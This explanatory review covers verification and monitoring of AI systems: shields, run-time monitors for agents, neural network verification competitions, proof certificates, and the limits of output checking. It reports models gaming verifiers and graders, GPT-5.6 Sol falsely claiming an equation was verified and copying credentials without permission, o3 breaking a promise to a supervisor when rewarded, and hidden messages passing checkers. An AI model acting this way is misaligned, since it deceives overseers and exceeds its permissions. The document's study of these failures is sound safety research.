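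The shield's caution reduced reward, though by less as the number of samples grew. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a very small risk, so the guarantee depends mainly on the proof. The method also needs a simulator or earlier data, because building the shield requires many trials of each action.

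Other researchers let the shield learn alongside the agent. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as new data arrive. The shield can learn that a blocked action is safe only if the agent tries it. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy that takes over when the main policy proposes an action that is too risky. It warns that if the shield wrongly admits unsafe actions early in training, the main policy can get stuck proposing them because they earn high rewards. A shield that is still learning therefore offers the least protection at the start of training, when the agent has also learned the least.

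### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are unsuitable for enforcement at run time, however good the model is. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program's steps and can only respond by halting it enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation.

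A monitor can act only on what the program has done so far. If a run breaks the rule only when a required event never happens, the monitor has no point at which to intervene, because halting early would also stop runs in which the event was still going to happen.

| Rule | Can a halting monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send no messages after reading a file | Yes | The monitor can halt the program before it sends |
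| Never deny a user access forever | No | Any wait so far could still end |
| Let nobody infer one value from another | No | The answer depends on what would happen in other runs |

Adding a deadline to the second rule, such as a maximum wait of 60 seconds, turns it into a safety property. But Schneider notes that not every safety property is enforceable. A monitor can detect that this deadline is approaching, but it cannot stop time, and halting the program would not give the user access.

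Monitors can enforce more rules if they can change what a program does as well as halt it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyzes monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. For example, a rule might require a shop's software to eventually deliver the goods for every payment it takes. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this rule, because the program might stop after taking the payment and before delivering the goods. A stronger monitor can hold back the payment until the program issues the delivery order, then release both. This works only if the delay does not matter and the monitor controls both steps.

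Shields can also replace actions, but Alshiekh and colleagues restrict their rules to safety properties. A car could satisfy a rule against collisions by never moving, so the learned policy still has to produce useful behavior.

### Rules for software agents

Schneider's rule about files and messages applies directly to a language-model agent that can read documents and send email. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and checks each action before the software carries it out. It needs no information about the language model.

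Such a monitor has an easier task than the braking shield in one respect, because it receives the exact tool name and recipient address directly rather than through a sensor. It is much harder to determine whether a message contains confidential information. The rule avoids that question by forbidding all messages after a file has been read, but this would also stop an assistant from emailing a colleague a lunch menu it had just read. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the weaker one it implies, but can forbid harmless runs.

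*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing more specific rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule could check whether the recipient is on an approved list and, if not, ask the user. The checks take milliseconds. In tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots.

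Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model were less complete. For the robots, they caught 70.96% of hazardous cases, and 95.56% of their alarms were correct. In driving tests, they prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios.

In *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a language model extracts rules from written policy documents and groups the rules by the actions they govern. When the monitored agent acts, a second agent retrieves the relevant rules, gathers evidence with tools, and combines the results into a probability that the action is safe. The system caught 90.1% of violations in tests. If it caught each violation independently with that probability, it would catch ten out of ten only 35% of the time.

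The guarantee from Alshiekh's shield covers every action that its model allows, whereas these detection rates describe the cases in a test set and may not hold for a different agent or new tools. Nobody has a complete model of what can follow from an email or a shell command, so designers of software agents usually can't compute the safe states as they can for a water tank. They can still enforce exact limits on individual actions, such as which folders an agent may write to.

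False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of unsafe actions and wrongly stops 1% of safe ones, and one action in 1,000 is unsafe. Out of 100,000 actions, it stops 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 999 safe ones, so about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. If a person must approve each stopped action, they will see so many harmless ones that they may no longer be reading carefully when a dangerous one appears.

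## Proving properties of the neural network itself

A shield filters a network's actions but leaves the network as it is. Neural network verification instead tries to prove that the network's own outputs satisfy a property for every input in some region. For an image classifier, the region might contain every version of a photograph x\* in which no pixel has changed by more than ε, and the property might be that the label stays the same. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write this question as

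f(x) ≥ 0 for every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε

where f(x) lists the margins by which the original label's score exceeds the others, and ‖x − x\*‖ is here the largest change to any pixel. A sound verifier never confirms a false property, and a complete one confirms every true property.

### Bounding a two-neuron network

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

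h₁ = max(0, x + 1), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ − h₂

Such units, called ReLUs, output 0 when the total is negative and the total itself otherwise. The task is to prove that y stays between 0 and 1.

The simplest method, interval propagation, works out the smallest and largest possible value at each step.

| Input x | h₁ | h₂ | Computed bounds on y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
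| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 |

The bounds in the first row are too loose because the interval calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x. For example, y could reach −1 only if h₁ were 0 and h₂ were 1, which would require x to be both −1 and 1. Splitting the input at 0 proves that y is never negative, but the upper bound on the right half is still 2. Halving the right half lowers this bound to 1.5, and further halving brings it closer to 1 without reaching it.

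Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on x. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual approach, which replaces each nonlinear unit with a straight line plus an error interval. Here h₁ always equals x + 1, since x + 1 is never negative. The other unit, h₂, stays within 0.25 of the line 0.5x + 0.25, so y stays within 0.25 of 0.5x + 0.75. This puts y between 0 and 1.5. To get the exact answer, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, h₂ on and h₂ off. If h₂ is on, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. If it is off, y = x + 1, which is at most 1 because x is at most 0.

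Each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these because many units never switch within a small region of inputs, and the verifiers split the rest into cases only where the bounds are too loose. But the problem is NP-hard, like many cases of rule extraction, so verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, which means they sometimes return "unknown".

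### Results from the 2026 competition

Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers created with Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108.

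Nearly a third of the questions were about very small networks that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. It settled 90.9% of the rest. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
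| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every question about the largest network, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel. It left 77 questions open on transformers about 1,800 times smaller, even though no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range. The benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases, and transformers also contain more complicated operations than ReLUs.

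Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One network trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correctly classified under any such change. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Eight of the 13 tools gave answers that the organizers counted as wrong, including missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955 such answers, which its developer attributes mainly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one.

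These counts can miss false proofs, because a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers and won that benchmark, but up to 77 of those proofs have no support from any other tool. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so competitors were unlikely to expose a mistake. ACT gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound as a method of proof, yet SobolBox had perfect scores on two benchmarks.

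### Checking the verifier's work

The organizers eventually want to require a proof with every claim that a property holds. Users would then have to trust only a small proof checker, as with SAT solvers. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains how this works for the verifier Marabou. Marabou's proof is a tree of cases, with a short calculation at the end of each branch. The calculation uses Farkas's lemma: if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction.

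For the two-neuron network, a certificate that y never reaches 1.1 needs two branches. With h₂ on, adding up the equations gives y = 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.1. With h₂ off, y = x + 1 and x ≤ 0 give y ≤ 1, which also contradicts y ≥ 1.1. The checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that the sums are right.

Proof certificates for larger networks can be enormous, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that producing them forces verifiers to turn off some optimizations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports shrinking them by an average of 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark. The checkers are also a weak point. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. *PICID* (2025) reports only one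 known formally verified checker, which could handle only small networks. PICID writes proofs in a standard format that existing checkers accept, and over 99% of its proofs passed.

Even a perfect proof usually describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation. In a common 64-bit format with downward rounding, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ equals 0 because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 equals 1. Parallel hardware can change the order of additions from one run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

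*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that rounding errors made two verifiers unsound. Szász and colleagues prove that even if a verifier's own arithmetic is flawless, correct bounds on the real-number network need not contain the outputs of the deployed one. They also built networks whose behavior changed with the computing environment, and these misled every verifier they tested. For ordinary networks, the differences matter mostly near a decision boundary. The competition awards full points for a counterexample that misses the boundary by up to 0.0001, so one tool can score for proving a property and another for giving a counterexample to it.

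Verifiers may analyze an exported copy of the network that differs from the original. *TorchLean* (2026) avoids this by defining the network once in Lean and checking the bounds against the same definition that the program executes.

### Learned certificates for controllers

A network that steers a drone acts repeatedly, so a bound on one output does not show where the drone will end up. Engineers can prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number that falls at every step, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. Let F(x) be the state that follows x under the network's control, and let 0 be the target. The conditions are

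V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 and V(F(x)) < V(x) for every other state x in a bounded region

If V and F are continuous and every state with V(x) ≤ c lies in the region, a system that starts in one of those states stays among them and approaches the target.

A barrier function B proves only that the system stays safe:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

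The system starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The same reasoning applies to a shield for a water tank, but here the argument does not require a finite list of states.

A network can propose either function, and a solver then checks the conditions. Suppose a controller overshoots its target, so that F(x) = −0.5x, and a network proposes V(x) = max(0, x) + 0.2 × max(0, −x). The solver finds a counterexample at x = −1, where the next state is 0.5 and V rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The engineers add x = −1 to the training data, and training raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.8. One step now takes V from x to 0.4x for positive x, and from 0.8|x| to 0.5|x| for negative x. The solver can prove that V falls in both cases, so the process ends.

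One competition benchmark tested a learned controller and Lyapunov function for a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. Each of its 80 test cases covered a ring of states where the Lyapunov function lies between two values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the only tools to prove any cases, each proved that the certificate holds in 68 of the rings and found counterexamples in the other 12.

The complete network had only 275 parameters, including those of a small network trained to imitate the drone's physics. As with a shield, the guarantee holds for a real drone only if this imitation is accurate enough.

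### Proofs built on explanations

The methods so far use little knowledge of how a particular network solves its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of the network to shorten a proof about its accuracy on all inputs. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49.

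The theorem always has the form "average accuracy is at least b". A proof that uses less computation generally gives a weaker bound.

| Proof | Operations | Average value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 64⁴ inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate the attention and copying steps, then check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
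| Use the full explanation without one of the tricks for combining bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because, in these networks, correct answers on certain simple inputs guarantee correct answers on the rest. The third proof approximates parts of the network using the explanation of what they do, and assumes the worst case for everything left over.

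These leftover errors are the main obstacle. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum typically has a size of about 10, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues found that such worst-case errors compound across the network's matrices until the bound becomes useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel.

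In these experiments, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds when the explanations behind them matched the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

The transformers had about 8,000 parameters and no feed-forward layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies feed-forward layers in networks that do clock-style arithmetic. Earlier researchers had described one such layer by listing its output for every input, which does not compress the layer's behavior. The paper instead explains the layer as computing a numerical integral.

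In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved statements about attention heads in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Earlier research had identified two heads that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove that each head's most-attended token stays the same when the numbers representing the words change by up to 0.0005. They succeeded for all 60 sentences with one head but for only one sentence with the other. Inspecting single inputs would not have revealed this difference.

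However, the regions are so small that the proofs cover no sentence except the original. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word. For results that span several layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% were stable.

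### The missing formula for good behavior

A model with a trillion parameters is more than 7,000 times as large as the biggest network in the competition, where each proof concerned small changes to one image. Faster verifiers would reduce this gap in size, but someone would still have to specify the property to prove and the region of inputs over which it should hold.

Even defining the region a proof should cover is hard for the competition's sentence classifiers. One must recognize when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. The benchmark's designers rewrote each question in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be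 harmless. A new phrasing of the question may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

The property is harder still to define for a general assistant. Gross and colleagues' theorem can use any scoring function, but somebody has to write that function. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, the function checks whether the answer is correct. Nobody has a formula that scores whether an answer to an arbitrary request is honest and harmless. Engineers could use a second network to score answers, but a proof would then establish only that the answers get high scores from that network, which can be wrong.

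## What a verified output leaves unknown about the network

Most specifications allow more than one output. Silva, Amaral and colleagues give this a simple notation in a study of programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In *DafnyCert* (2026), the set of acceptable outputs for an input x is

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}

where Q is the condition that the specification places on the output. A sound checker guarantees that an accepted output belongs to A(x), but it has no influence on which member of the set the network proposes. Someone who knows nothing else about the network can therefore count only on

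harm of the accepted output ≤ max H(y) for y in A(x)

where H(y) is the harm that output y would do. The guarantee is only as good as the most harmful acceptable output.

### Ten bits of choice in a timetable

Suppose a school asks a network for a timetable. The specification requires every class to get its lessons and forbids booking a teacher or room twice at the same time. These rules settle everything except ten pairs of lessons. Each pair has an early lesson and a late one, shared between two teachers who take one each, in either order. There are therefore 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valid timetables, so the network has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of choice in each answer, one for each pair.

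Suppose also that each pair consists of a long-serving teacher and a new one, and that the accepted timetable gives the new teacher the late lesson all ten times. Ten fair coin tosses would produce this result once in 1,024 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Several others remain, and the checker accepts the timetable whichever is true. The network may have copied a bias from old timetables. It may have wrongly treated the order of the staff list as a ranking. Or training may have rewarded it for timetables that drew few complaints, and long-serving teachers complain more.

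Ten bits can also carry a hidden message of any two letters, and 40 weekly timetables could carry 85 letters. A checker that tests only for double bookings and missing lessons would not detect such a message, though there is no reason to expect a timetabling network to hide one.

### What the check leaves out

The school's rules do not cover fairness, the distance between classrooms, or whether a teacher has time to collect a child from nursery, so a valid timetable can be very poor in all these respects.

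The network may also add a note that it has shared out the late lessons evenly. The checker does not read the note, so an accepted timetable can come with a false description. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, once updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although the script had assigned the expected result without computing it.

A model that writes timetables may also do other tasks, and its record on checked tasks is weak evidence of how it will behave on unchecked ones. In one incident, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running. When a remote job could not read its files, the model searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

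Finally, a certificate covers a single input. As long as the checker runs every term, it will reject a bad proposal, and the school will lose only time. But if the school stops checking after ten good years, it will be relying on the network's behavior on new inputs, which the earlier certificates don't cover.

### Patterns across many outputs

Some properties of a network show up only across many outputs. Suppose the network gives new teachers the late lesson 60% of the time. In one timetable, this typically means six times out of ten, which is weak evidence of bias because fair coin tosses would produce six or more 38% of the time. In 100 timetables, it means about 600 times out of 1,000, which fair tosses would reach less than once in a billion tries.

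Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of such cases. They describe a system by the set T of all its possible runs. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so an observer can judge each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set **H** of acceptable systems, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ **H**. Whether one run is acceptable can then depend on the others. For example, a requirement might limit a service's average response time over all its runs to one second. A five-second response is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

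Confidentiality is another hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the range of outputs reveals nothing. A version that always outputs the secret would produce only outputs the original allowed, but each one would leak the secret. Similarly, a network could use a teacher's medical record to decide who gets the first late lesson, and every timetable would still be valid.

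To detect this, the school could run the network twice, changing only the medical record, and compare the timetables, though this takes many runs if the network chooses partly at random. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys formal methods for specifying and checking requirements that compare multiple runs, such as this one and robustness. However, a proof would have to cover every run the system can produce, which here means analyzing the network, and the main attraction of checking outputs was that it avoided this analysis.

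Patterns in a model's output can affect another model trained on it, even if no person can read them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. A program that checked the sequences for any mention of cats would have passed them all. It is still disputed how general the effect is, and the paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a way of adjusting a model that takes relatively little compute.

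### Training rewards whatever passes

Training against a checker also rewards outputs that pass through a gap in the specification. Suppose a model solves a hard problem properly in 1% of its attempts, exploits a gap in 10%, and fails in the rest. If the developers train it to imitate its accepted attempts, and it does so perfectly, the acceptance rate rises from 11% to 100%. But only one attempt in 11 is then a proper solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls the other ten "accepted errors" and points out that training rewards them just like correct answers. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automated checks.)

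*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier as exact in mathematics and code but a proxy elsewhere. For code, the verifier is exact only relative to the specification. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model with 7 billion parameters on Dafny's verification results for 618 programming tasks. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for one that compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. A filter blocked attempts to change the specification or switch off verification.

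On 265 separate tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Logged answers to five of these tasks show that the model sometimes passed without working out a solution. One specification required only a result of at least 0, and the model returned 0. Another included a function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. Both programs met their specifications, so Dafny correctly accepted them.

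The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of tasks and removed those with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications. In a new training run, the average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247, then fell to 0.097. These rewards are lower than the first run's 0.581, but the remaining tasks were also harder, so the difference does not measure how much of the first result came from exploitation.

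Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar problem with a checker for logical rules. Models received descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and had to find a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested whether the rule gave the right direction for every train in the task. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed. To catch them, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, because a list of old names would then fail while a rule about red cars would still work.

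GPT-5-nano took this shortcut on 368 of 1,000 tasks, and the larger GPT-5 took it on four. For GPT-5-mini, the number rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Models trained without automated checks took no shortcuts. Two of the three Olmo models trained with automated checks also took none, so this kind of training does not always lead to shortcuts.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original checker and one with the renaming test. With the original checker, the two scores began to diverge after about 250 steps and differed by about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming test, the difference stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one small model and one type of puzzle, but it shows that fixing a flaw in the checker can remove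 the incentive to exploit it.

Language models used as graders have gaps that are harder to close. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models on medical questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the grader. The weak grader gave undeserved credit about 39% of the time at first, and this rate rose by about 25 percentage points during training. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving.

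Exploitation can also make test results hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's estimated time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure. The estimate rises to more than 270 hours, which is beyond the test's reliable range, if cheating counts as success.

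### Models that follow the grader

Instead of a set of tricks, a model could learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions. The two also earn the same rewards, so the reward signal does not favor either one during training.

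Højmark and colleagues separated the grader's influence on a model from the developer's by changing what the model believed each preferred. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one behavior and the developer's leadership preferred the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in behavior between the copies measures how much the model follows the grader. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but it did less well with a model trained to please users.

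They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
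| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who tested it only under that condition would have thought training had improved it.

The pattern also appeared in a test about falsifying reports and, on average, across 14 coding tests that measured harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two more models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's style preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the same measure rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating version.

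The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The rise during training is better supported than any single figure, because the researchers used the same documents at each stage.

Højmark and colleagues' argument also applies to proof checkers, which they did not study. A flawless checker with a perfect specification would remove the reward for wrong answers, but it would not distinguish a model whose goal is to pass the check from one whose goal is the intended result. The difference would appear only on tasks that the checker doesn't cover.

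### Ways to limit the choice, and their costs

The most direct remedy is a specification that allows only one output for each input. Silva and colleagues call such a specification strong, and their tool tests for it by using Dafny to try to prove that any two outputs allowed for the same input are equal. To show that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a second program that also verifies but gives a different output. Of 3,910 verified Dafny programs, 587 had strong specifications and 3,323 had weak ones. These figures do not measure how common weak specifications are in practice, because a language model was asked to write weak ones on purpose for one of the two source collections.

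Among the single-program files in that collection, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled strong (70.2%) were actually weak. One of them was for a program that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder. If the only rung is at height 463 and each step can be at most 1, the right answer is 462, but the specification accepted any answer of 0 or more.

A specification can allow exactly one output for each input and still not match the task description, as one in a second collection did. Marra and colleagues also warn that overly restrictive constraints can make a system perform worse. The school could, for instance, demand the valid timetable that comes first in alphabetical order, but this might favor teachers whose names begin with A. It would also be harder to check, because the certificate would have to prove that no earlier timetable is valid, and the network could still return nothing.

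Another remedy is to give the network a narrow task and only the information it needs. A network that never receives medical records cannot leak them through a timetable, however it makes its choices. The school then needs separate software for everything else, and loses the convenience of an assistant that can use a teacher's medical records to plan around their treatment.

The school could also remove the network's influence on the result by having a solver list all 1,024 timetables and picking one at random. If the network supplies a shortlist instead, it keeps some influence, since every timetable on the list could favor the same people. Listing every acceptable output is impossible for most programs and proofs. Random choice also helps only if most acceptable outputs are harmless. For example, a random number of at least 0 is almost never the right number of rungs.

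Choosing at random also gives up quality. One compromise is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in work announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The concern was that an agent maximizing a score may cause harm the score leaves out, such as crashing the stock market to make money. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks the options by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If a share p of all options is harmful, the chance of picking a harmful one is at most p/q.

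Suppose one of the 1,024 timetables would do serious harm that the score misses. Picking at random from the best eighth, which is 128 timetables, limits the chance of choosing the harmful one to 1/128, or about 0.8%. A program that always picks the highest-scoring timetable might choose it every time. But if a tenth of the timetables were harmful, random picking would only limit the chance of choosing a harmful one to 80%.

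The remaining option is to study the network itself. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, altering the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward, which is evidence that the representation influenced that behavior. Checking finished outputs could not have revealed these internal representations. Such methods still give only a partial view of large models.

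### When the network can stay opaque

Nobody needs to understand a network that factors numbers, because anyone can check its answers by multiplication. For 91, the only acceptable answer is 7 × 13. Similarly, a chip designer who only needs a theorem to be true can use any valid proof, even a long and ugly one. In both cases, the network's reasons are irrelevant as long as it produces only the checked answer and nobody uses its outputs for another purpose, such as training a second model.

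The number of acceptable outputs is therefore a poor guide to how much the network's opacity matters. The school could add a rule that new teachers take between four and six of the ten late lessons. This leaves 672 of the 1,024 timetables, so the network still has 9.4 bits of choice, but it can no longer give new teachers all the late lessons. It could still put the same four people in late lessons every week. Preventing that would take another rule that compares one timetable with the next.

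## Proposals for guarantees covering a whole AI system

A checker can confirm that a timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. Whether the timetable harms anyone depends on what happens after the school adopts it, and some researchers want guarantees about such consequences too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers combine:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
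- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model

Let π be the system's policy and m the world model. The specification ψ assigns them a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, for example the probability that a warehouse robot finishes its shift without hitting anyone. The verifier calculates this number or a bound on it. The system passes if the result is in a permitted range, such as 0.9999 or higher, even if the network behind π is opaque.

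Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgments by a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
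| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten logic for limited properties | Tests with randomized details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic in which networks recognize some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Search that also uses the system's internal states |
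| 6 | | Handwritten logic for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in all contexts | The same, starting where problems are likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

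"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers only verifiers at level 8 or above strong enough. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. A level 9 proof that uses a level 1 simulator shows only that the system is safe in the simulator. A level 4 specification can contain a learned symbol for *person*, which is vulnerable to the reasoning shortcuts described earlier. Level 5 world models suit software whose specification mentions only inputs and outputs, such as lean-zip's round-trip theorem.

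### When the world model may be wrong

When an event cannot be assigned a single probability, the world model may return a set of probability distributions for each action. A conservative verifier then uses the worst case among them, as the robust shields described earlier do.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way. The model can allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, instead of predicting where they will walk, and the verifier then has to prove safety for every path. This assumption is easy to audit but can make the system useless. A robot that needs two seconds to stop would have to stay 6 meters plus its own stopping distance away from everyone, so it could not move along a crowded pavement.

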